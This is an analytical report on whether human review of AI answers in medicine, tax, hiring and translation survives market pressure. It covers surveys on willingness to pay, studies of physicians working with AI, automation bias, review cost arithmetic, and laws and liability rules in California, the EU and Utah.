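| A human re-reviews rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

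Applicants valued having a human make the final decision about as much as eliminating two-thirds of the mistakes, but they didn't distinguish much between a large human role and a small one. A system in which the AI made suggestions and a human decided on every applicant gained 28.7 points over one that left everything to the AI. The gain was still 25.7 points when the AI rejected people first and a human decided only among the rest, even though no human could then catch the AI's wrong rejections. A company could therefore cut most of the human work without losing much of the system's appeal to applicants.

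Applicants also valued the right to a human re-review about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified people or 30%. If they had wanted it only to correct errors, they should have valued it more at 30%. People who value a hearing for its own sake will keep wanting one as AI improves, but in the example of the 1,000 buyers, better AI makes review less valuable. The test couldn't establish that applicants' preference for human decisions was similarly stable across error rates. Its lowest error rate was also 10%, far above what customers would accept from a good tax or medical service.

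However, the job seekers, who care most about having a human, aren't the customers of a hiring system. The employer buys it and would pay for the human. A person the system may reject also has more reason to want a human to hear their case than a person asking a chatbot which allergy pill to take. The experiment also measures choice only at equal price.

### Paying to keep humans out

AI users would apparently pay to avoid having humans review their conversations. In Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between hypothetical monthly plans. The plans differed in price and in whether humans reviewed the user's conversations, the company trained its AI on them, or answers contained sponsored content.

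Zou used these choices to work out how large a discount users would need to accept each feature. Users needed the largest discount, $11.20 a month, to let humans read their conversations, compared with $6.46 for sponsored content and $2.97 for training. They would pay $15.24 a month to keep humans from reading their conversations for the most sensitive tasks, and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive.

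These amounts measure how users value monitoring by the provider. The reader in Zou's plans is a company employee whom the user didn't choose and who may do nothing for her, while a doctor at Counsel reads the conversation because the patient asked for help. The same patient could sensibly pay $11.20 a month to keep the company's staff out of her chats and $29 to bring a doctor into one of them, so Zou's result isn't evidence that people don't want human review.

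The two can still affect each other. Some people ask a chatbot about a symptom because they would be embarrassed to tell a person, and they may decline a doctor's review for the same reason. The embarrassment is probably greatest for questions where a mistake would be serious. Zou didn't ask about this.

The result matters more for monitoring itself. Monitoring may be cheap enough for companies to keep during a price war, but if customers dislike it this much, a company could attract them by promising that no human will ever read their conversations. Those customers would get more privacy, but later customers would lose a check that might have caught a dangerous fault.

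The plans were hypothetical, so $11.20 is probably too high. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Price was the main reason for 38% of their choices. Zou also left out cases where people rejected both plans, so the figures describe people who would have bought one.

### What people say about doctors and approval

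Most people like the idea of a doctor's review when it costs them nothing. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, surveyed 275 Australians about AI-written summaries of medical appointments. 88% agreed that they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed the summary first, and 3% disagreed. No other statement about the summaries got as much agreement.

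The participants also compared a consultation summary written by an AI with one written by a clinician. They strongly preferred the AI's for its quality, empathy and usefulness, and were barely better than chance at telling which was which. They still wanted a doctor to check the AI's work, so a service that lets the AI write and pays a doctor only to check would suit them well, and would also need less of the doctor's time.

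The 88% figure measures comfort and doesn't predict sales, because respondents had no reason to turn down a free check. In the same survey, 68% said they would rather have an AI summary than none, and 64% expected to consent to AI summaries in the future.

Many people want the final say for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, which ranged from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. On a five-point scale, they trusted an AI agent working alone less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a human and an AI together (3.43).

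When asked how they wanted the AI to do each task, respondents often described what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and the human stays involved or keeps the final decision. One participant wanted the AI to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The human here is the customer, so this is mostly user approval rather than human review. Respondents explicitly asked for human review, approval or control in only 9% of the descriptions, though others may have wanted it without saying so.

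Respondents were least willing to hand mental health and emotional support over to an AI, and trusted it least with that task. They also named some of the lowest prices for it. The median for a one-time automated service was $5, compared with $10 across all tasks, and 44% would pay nothing. Wheeler and colleagues asked only about the price of an automated version, so people who would pay little or nothing for an AI may still have been willing to pay a good deal for a therapist.

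### What each study measured

The evidence that people prefer a human looks strong or weak depending on what they had to give up. In the table, "use of advice" means that people received advice from a source they hadn't chosen, and researchers observed what they did with it. That is stronger evidence than people saying they feel comfortable, but it doesn't show whether they would pay for a human.

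| Study | What it measured | Preference for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Liking | Strong for a doctor's check, none for a doctor's writing |
| Wheeler and colleagues | Liking | Moderate |
| Yang and colleagues | Use of advice | Clear, especially for risky loans |
| *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* | Liking and use of advice | None for AI under human supervision |
| Greubel and colleagues | Use of advice | None, as the AI persuaded people more |
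| Wang and colleagues | Choice at equal price | Strong |
| Zou | Hypothetical payment | Negative, but for provider monitoring |
| Hanaki and colleagues | Real payment | None |
| Abel and Johnson | Real payment | None |

Both studies with real payments found no premium for a human, but they compared a human's work with an AI's, whereas Counsel and Credit Karma sell a person's check on an AI answer the customer already has. That check could be worth a lot even to a customer who would pay no more for a doctor's answer than for an AI's, because a second opinion from a different source can catch errors that the first one missed.

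The random-price method from Osaka could measure this directly. A company could give users a free AI answer, ask each for the most she would pay to have a doctor check it, then draw a random price and sell her the check if her offer is at least that high. It should exclude anyone who needs a prescription. If the company also told half the users how often the AI is wrong, it could see how much of the demand comes from the risk of error and how much from wanting a person. Until someone runs such a test, TurboTax Live's growth is the best evidence that many people will pay for a human, although the service combines review with other help.

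### Does the preference fade with experience?

People seem to want less help from either humans or algorithms as they get better at a task. In the second Osaka experiment, students' offers for advice fell over the 20 rounds by roughly 0.8 points for the algorithm and 0.6 for the experts. Their own forecasts improved by about two points over those rounds, which left less for any adviser to add. Most users of a medical AI won't get better at diagnosis this way, so their demand for a doctor may not fall for the same reason.

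The students offered more for the algorithm's advice when it had improved their earlier forecasts, but their offers for the experts' advice didn't rise significantly after good results. A long run of useful answers could therefore raise what people will pay for AI while having little direct effect on what they will pay for a human. It might still reduce sales of human review by convincing users that the AI's answers don't need checking.

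Surveys suggest that people with more experience of AI trust it more, but they can't show which comes first, because people who already like or trust AI may be more likely to try it. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than people who hadn't, by about 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Zou found that 76% of people who used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, ranked it among the three platforms they trusted most, compared with 41% of those who only knew of it. Abel and Johnson found that people who knew a lot about AI and people who knew little did not differ significantly in how they responded to the AI label.

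None of these researchers followed the same customers for years, so their results don't show whether demand for human review lasts, which a company would need to know before hiring doctors for a human tier. Dietvorst's early experiments suggest that any decline may not be smooth. If people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, demand for human review could shrink while a service appears to work well, then jump after a widely reported mistake, when the company may already have let its reviewers go.

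## Does human review make the AI's output better?

A person can reassure customers without improving the answer, as the bankers did at the German savings bank. Removing human review is therefore a loss only if the reviewer caught mistakes that would have cost more than her time, or gave customers something besides accuracy.

A review is worth its cost when

e × s × L − h > c

Here e is the AI's error rate, s is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and c is the reviewer's cost. Finally, h is the average harm per answer from wrong overrides, in which the reviewer replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

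Suppose an uncaught error costs $1,000 and a review costs $10. The reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors but wrongly changes one in 200 of its correct answers, which also costs $1,000. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, catching errors saves an average of $30 per answer and wrong changes cost $4.75, so the review is worth about $25, more than its $10 cost. If the AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time, catching errors saves $3 and wrong changes cost $4.98, so review does slightly more harm than good even before counting the $10. With these numbers, routine review is worth its cost only if the AI's error rate is above about 2.5%.

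At the 0.5% error rate, higher stakes don't make review worthwhile, because they also make wrong overrides more expensive. But if a more careful reviewer overrode only one correct answer in 2,000, a $10 review would be worth buying whenever an error would cost more than about $4,000, as a missed cancer or a botched contract easily could.

### How people and AI perform together

Most experiments test people making decisions with an AI's advice, which is slightly different from reviewing its output. They are still relevant because a reviewer also sees the AI's answer and has the last word. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations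 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Whether human review helped depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews.

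In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, revised from a 2023 paper) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, even though the predictions were good. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

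General physicians using a language model scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than the model did alone in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians who could consult the model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who couldn't consult it.

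Newer trials show larger gains for physicians who use AI, but still no clear advantage over the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. In both arrangements, physicians did better than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with their sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

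The physicians benefited greatly, but letting them decide lowered accuracy by five percentage points compared with the AI alone. The study's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases that the AI got wrong, and a wrong one in 67 of the 644 that it got right. If those rates held elsewhere, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 24% of the time for such physicians to improve its answers.

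This probably overstates how often a reviewer would do harm. The physicians had committed to an answer first, and 61 of the 67 wrong decisions came from physicians who started out wrong and stayed wrong. A doctor who only reads the AI's answer should override it less often, but may also catch fewer errors.

### Why a doctor's own score doesn't measure her value as a checker

In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives Microsoft's figures. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians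 47%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a smaller gap in another comparison, where an OpenAI model was correct or close to it in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians.

These scores show whether the AI or a physician should make the first diagnosis if only one can, but not how much a physician would add by checking the AI's work, because Microsoft's physicians diagnosed each case from scratch. In every 100 of the hard cases, the AI missed 17 and the physicians solved 36, but those 36 could include all 17 of the AI's misses or none of them.

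Checking a diagnosis can also be easier than making one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may notice that the AI's suggestion doesn't fit a blood test. But she also has to leave correct diagnoses alone. If doctors always replaced the AI's diagnosis with their own, accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%. Researchers could test review directly by giving doctors the AI's diagnoses, including the wrong ones, and counting how many errors they corrected and how many they introduced.

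Doctors often disagree about what counts as an error, which limits what any one of them can catch. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians judged whether real patient visits contained an error. Their agreement scored 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A customer who bought two reviews of the same answer might get two different verdicts. The study tested the reverse of human review, with an AI checking clinicians' work. By the physicians' ratings, the AI reduced treatment errors by 12.7%.

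### Automation bias

People tend to approve what a machine proposes, even when they have evidence against it. Researchers call this automation bias and first described it in aviation. It can make a careful review as useless as a nominal one. A doctor, for example, may read every line of an AI's answer and still approve a mistake.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

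In a study cited by *Black Box Warning*, clinicians reading heart traces accepted a machine's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, so they presumably caught about three-quarters of these errors. Chanda's physicians did worse, ending up right in only a third of the cases that the AI got wrong. The 60% in the worked example is therefore somewhat optimistic.

People are more likely to give up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one when a source appears to support the AI. When physicians in Chanda's study had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer. If they thought a source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random. Companies often add sources so that people can check an answer, but these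 physicians seem to have taken them as a reason to stop checking.

Training in AI may not prevent reviewers from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which physicians trained in AI received either only correct AI advice or advice that included some errors. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that those given only correct advice scored 84.9%, and those given some erroneous advice scored 14 points lower.

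A better AI gives reviewers less practice at finding errors. A doctor who checks 15 answers an hour for 40 hours a week sees about 30 errors a week if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but only three if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same happens to reviewers, better AI weakens the case for routine review because reviewers have fewer errors to find and miss a larger share of them.

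Time pressure probably adds to the problem. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a trial registration, lists pressure to be efficient and fatigue during long shifts among the likely causes of uncritical approval. It gives these as reasons to run the trial, not as findings. Still, a doctor with four minutes per patient has little time to work through a case independently, and approving the AI's answer is the quickest way to finish.

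Automation bias may be weaker in real clinics than experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't. Software could barely distinguish the two sets, so the physicians don't seem to have copied the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot's assessment had been wrong.

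### When customers do the checking

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates shoppers who let an AI agent choose among six products. The agent favours products near the top of a list, as real AI agents do. The platform learns to sell the top places, the sellers learn to write descriptions that sway the agent, and shoppers lose 37% of the value they would get in a fair market.

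In the simulation, shoppers who override 10% of the agent's recommendations reduce that harm by 9%. Overriding 20% reduces it by 20%, and overriding half reduces it by only 59%. Shoppers override at random, so the harm falls roughly in proportion to the share of recommendations they override. Someone who overrode only suspicious recommendations could do better. However, the simulated shoppers always pick the best product when they override, which real shoppers can't do.

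This evidence is about user approval, so it doesn't show what an expert could achieve by checking every answer. It does suggest that improving the AI can help more than asking customers to watch it. When Affonso removed the agent's biases, the harm disappeared without any overrides.

### What review offers besides accuracy

A named doctor is accountable for her decision because the patient can ask her why she chose one drug over another, and she can lose her licence if she was careless. A company can provide part of this accountability without a reviewer, as Credit Karma does by promising to pay penalties for calculation errors. Compensation works well for a tax penalty but poorly for a late diagnosis.

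A person can also handle cases that the AI wasn't built for. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists improved when they received patient information that the AI didn't have. A reviewer who reads the same chat as the AI lacks this advantage. A doctor who joins the conversation can ask about something the patient never mentioned, so spending four minutes on questions may be more useful than spending them reading the chat. Systems like Microsoft's now ask questions too, which will narrow the doctor's advantage.

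Review can reveal faults that affect many users at once, because an AI gives the same wrong answer to everybody who asks the same question. If a reviewer notices the pattern, the company can correct the fault for all of them. The patient who paid $29 for that review gets only a small part of the benefit, so sales of reviews understate their value.

A company doesn't have to review every answer to find such faults. Suppose an update introduces the same mistake into one in 200 answers at a service with 10,000 conversations a day. If doctors read 100 random conversations a day and recognise the mistake in 60% of the cases they see, they have about an 88% chance of finding it within a week. At $10 a reading, the week's review costs $7,000, compared with $700,000 for reading everything. About 350 people would receive the faulty answer in that week. This is provider monitoring if the doctors read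 the chats afterwards.

### Reviewing everything, flagged cases or a sample

Companies can also review only the answers that are most likely to be wrong. In Chanda's study, physicians rated whether the AI's sources supported its answers. The AI was right 92.9% of the time when at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when none did. The unsupported answers made up a fifth of the total but contained 13 of the 24 errors.

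The table shows the net gain over reviewing nothing when that pattern is applied to 1,000 answers, with the same costs and reviewer as in the worked example.

| AI error rate | Review everything | Review the flagged fifth | Review a random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15,300 | $13,300 | $1,500 |
| 2% | −$2,900 | $3,500 | −$300 |
| 0.5% | −$12,000 | −$1,400 | −$1,200 |

At a 5% error rate, reviewing everything is slightly better than reviewing only flagged answers, because the flag misses almost half the errors. At 2%, only flagged review is worth paying for. At 0.5%, the 200 flagged answers contain fewer than three errors, so even flagged review loses money. A more accurate flag that selected 20 answers containing half the errors would gain about $1,200. Review can therefore remain worthwhile for a shrinking share of answers as AI improves, provided the flags improve too.

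Flags may also help reviewers pay attention, because errors are more common among flagged cases. A doctor who knows that a third of the cases she reviews contain errors has a reason to read each one closely. But in Chanda's study, three physicians rated each question, which would cost more than the review itself. To keep flagging affordable, a service would need software that rates questions nearly as well.

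Reviewing only flagged answers misses errors that look right. In the dermatology study, 11 of the 24 errors came with a source that seemed to support them. A service that reviewed only unsupported answers would have sent all 11 to customers unchecked, and wouldn't have learned about them unless doctors also read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

Such samples must be fairly large to show that an AI is good enough. At Nolla, the acne service in Utah, a 10% sample of 750 patients is 75 prescriptions. If doctors found no errors in those 75, they could be 95% sure only that the error rate was below about 4%. They would need about 120 error-free prescriptions to show that it was below 2.5%, the rate below which routine review stops paying for itself in the worked example, and about 600 to show that it was below 0.5%.

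## Can law and liability keep human review in place?

A company that reviews its AI's answers has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and the law can narrow that gap in several ways. A mandate makes every company pay for review, so none loses customers by providing it. A right to reach a human makes companies pay for staff, roughly in proportion to how many customers ask for one. Licensing forbids companies to sell certain things, such as prescriptions, without a qualified person. Liability makes companies pay for mistakes in unreviewed answers, and disclosure rules can make those answers harder to sell.

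### Mandates for review

The clearest mandates apply to health insurers. California bars health plans from denying care based solely on an algorithm (Elliott, 2026, *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*). Georgia will let insurers use AI to speed up approvals, but from 2027 a human must review and approve every denial.

These laws require review only where a mistake would hurt the patient most. An insurer can approve a knee operation automatically but needs a person to refuse it. If the insurer refuses one request in ten, the mandate costs about a tenth as much as reviewing every request. A similar rule for medical chatbots could require a doctor's review when the AI tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, but not when it tells them to go to hospital.

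The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of AI but requires less. Article 14 makes developers design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them, but it generally doesn't require a person to check each output before anyone relies on it. High-risk systems include AI that assesses whether someone can repay a loan, screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in many medical devices. Ordinary translation and tax software isn't on the high-risk list. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to delay it until 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

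### The right to reach a person

When hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account, the company's chatbot offered four times to connect her to a person and never did, Elliott writes. California has passed a law that, from 1 January 2027, requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or give the customer an appointment within one business day. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), companies must also try to keep later waits to 15 minutes each and an hour in total.

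The law defines a customer service agent as someone who helps with the sale and delivery of goods and services, including technical problems, so the person a customer reaches doesn't have to know whether the AI's answer was right. A TurboTax customer could ask why her payment failed, but the law wouldn't entitle her to have a tax expert check her return.

The law also leaves out services, or parts of services, that are free with an option to pay for an upgrade. Many AI health and translation services sell human review this way. Counsel and Doctronic are almost certainly too small for the law to cover anyway.

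Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each of 1,000 stranded customers as a violation, the company could owe almost $10 million. If it counted the faulty phone system as one violation, the company would owe at most $5,000, about six weeks' pay for a full-time agent earning $20 an hour.

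The software companies Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already preparing by building handoffs to humans into their AI products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company that uses Zendesk therefore saves a little on the software each time it passes a customer to its staff.

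Europeans have a stronger right to human review, but it covers fewer cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. When a contract or the customer's consent allows such a decision, the customer can ask a person to step in and can contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, so a lender can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass the score along.

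Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions about them, but it probably doesn't cover an AI that tells a patient her mole looks harmless. The patient herself decides whether to see a doctor, so she would have no right under Article 22 to have one check the AI's answer.

Since June 2026, EU customers who buy financial services online through a chatbot or similar tool can ask to speak to a person before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. That person's job is to explain the contract, so a robo-adviser could comply without anyone checking its choice of funds. More specific EU laws can take precedence for some products, such as mortgages.

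| Law | When a person steps in | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609, from January 2027 | When a large company's customer asks | Helps with the purchase or product |
| GDPR Article 22, since 2018 | After a serious automated decision, on request | Reconsiders the decision |
| EU rules on online financial services, since June 2026 | Before the customer signs, on request | Explains the contract |
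| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | After a consequential decision against someone, on request | Reconsiders it, with power to overturn it |
| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | While a high-risk system is in use | Oversees the system and can override it |

None of these laws requires a company to check an AI's advice before a customer acts on it. They could still help keep human review in place indirectly, because a lender that must keep trained people available for appeals has already paid part of the fixed cost of offering review.

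### How Utah waived its licensing rules

Licensing has protected the doctor's role more effectively. American law lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so an AI company has to employ them to sell prescriptions. Utah is testing what happens when the state lifts that rule. Its legislature created an AI office in 2024 that can temporarily waive regulations for companies with new technology.

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced a partnership with the company Doctronic on the country's first program to let an AI take part in decisions on renewing prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment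 With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

A patient confirms her identity online and answers the chatbot's questions about her health. The AI looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. It can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The renewable drugs don't include controlled substances, injections or drugs that need routine lab tests. If a case looks complicated, the AI passes it to a doctor.

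In Doctronic's Utah pilot, a doctor must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI renews prescriptions directly and doctors review every decision afterwards, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases at this stage. In both accounts, doctors stop approving renewals in advance after 250 patients, compared with 100 at Nolla, and eventually check only a random sample.

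The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the program. Their letter, quoted in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty. Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the board, objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He also said he often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months.

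The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials argued that the program was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal, and added that the board's role is only advisory. Their main argument will no longer apply once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed tighter rules, including removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. By July the state had taken several drugs off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

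The office decided not to require patients to share their full medical records. It recommended that Doctronic ask for the records or offer a free appointment with a doctor or other licensed provider, but let patients decline both. Other ways to get a refill often involve little checking too. A Utah pharmacist can supply a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and clinics often approve refills from a queue with limited review of each patient. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient and talk to them in person, which partly makes up for the missing information.

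In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor supported the renewal 97% of the time. The AI sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and both doctors would want more information on about 22 of them. Without advance review, those 22 patients could already have their drugs. Those renewals wouldn't necessarily be harmful. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months and rated the disagreements between the AI and doctors as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. But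 Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data, and the state has since started an independent review. The sample is also small. If none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the state could be 95% sure only that the risk was below about 1.2%.

In July Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare found that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the AI office had set up a joint working group with the medical board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a term of 12 months from signing. Drug Topics (2026) dates the signing to late 2025 and the medical board dates it to 6 January 2026, so the agreement expires around the end of 2026 unless Utah extends it.

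Doctronic has a strong financial reason to want the next stage, in which doctors review only a sample of renewals. At two minutes per renewal, reviewing 1,000 costs about $4,000 in doctors' pay, while reviewing a 10% sample costs about $400. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. A licensing requirement can therefore keep a doctor in place for decades, but only until a state lifts it.

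### Making companies pay for mistakes

Liability can preserve review even if no law requires it. In the heater instructions example, a translation costs $1, a linguist's review adds $10, and mistakes in an unreviewed translation do an average of $8 of harm to other people. If the translation company has to pay for that harm, it must charge $9 for an unreviewed translation and $11 for a reviewed one. A shop that values review at $4 will now buy it, because review adds $2 to the price instead of $10.

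Liability keeps review in place only if most victims get compensation. If half of them do, the unreviewed translation costs $5, and the shop won't pay the $6 difference. The company has to pay for at least three-quarters of the harm before the shop chooses review. Victims won't claim if they can't afford a lawyer or never learn that a translation error caused their burns.

Liability also lets a company prevent harm in the cheapest way. Suppose 50 cents of extra computing removed three-quarters of the $8 in harm. The unreviewed translation would then cost $3.50, including compensation. The shop would be right to skip the linguist, but a mandate would still require it to pay for her review.

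Companies can weaken this incentive through their terms of service. Doctronic's terms said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 does $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10 per renewal, but with a $200 cap the company expects to pay only two cents. The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. A State of Utah presentation to the medical board lists updates to the terms to clarify liability.

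Grok Bot is an AI that phones businesses to negotiate bills and book appointments. Its terms make users legally responsible for the calls, including compliance with laws on recording and automated calling, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). A user who reads the live transcript can notice that the bot has agreed to the wrong appointment, but she is much less likely to know whether a state requires everyone on the call to consent to recording. Buyers who overlook the terms won't demand a lower price for taking on this legal risk, so the company saves the cost of managing it without losing sales.

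But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Neither the person who answers Grok Bot's call nor the customer burned by the heater accepted the terms. Terms of service therefore protect a company better against its own customers than against outsiders.

The EU is about to strengthen the customers' position. Its new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, and it can't use its terms to exclude or cap that liability. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove, a court can presume the defect or its link to the harm.

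The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a missed tax credit or a bad clause in a contract. It also excludes information itself, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong advice is a software fault or merely false information. In the heater case, the manufacturer or importer can be liable too, because poor safety instructions can make the heater defective. The buyer of the translation therefore has its own reason to hire a linguist.

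Under the directive, a company can be liable even if it wasn't careless, so a doctor's approval of the answer is no defense. Review saves the company money only if the doctor catches errors. The company has less incentive to make review effective where the reviewer takes the blame instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. If a doctor's malpractice insurance pays for mistakes, an AI company has good reason to have her approve answers but little reason to give her time to read them.

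Liability also does little to deter a company that couldn't pay the damages. A start-up with $2 million in the bank can lose no more than that, even if its AI does $50 million of harm. A law could require insurance, as many places do for doctors and drivers. Insurers would then have reason to charge companies more for giving unreviewed answers if those answers led to more claims.

### Disclosure rules that reward review

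California's AB 3030 gives health providers a small incentive to have a person review AI-written messages but doesn't require it. Since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices have had to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and explain how to reach a person. They can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Messages about bills and appointments are exempt.

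The reward for reviewing a message depends on how patients react to the disclaimer. A minute of a doctor's reading costs about $2. If the disclaimer led one patient in ten to call, and each call took ten minutes of a doctor's time, sending a message unreviewed would also cost about $2 on average. Practices whose patients ignore disclaimers would save money by sending messages unreviewed with the disclaimer attached.

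Under AB 3030, a reviewed message doesn't have to mention AI. The law sets no minimum time for review, so a message that was skimmed qualifies for the same exemption as one that was read carefully. The patient may not know whether her doctor wrote the message or skimmed it.

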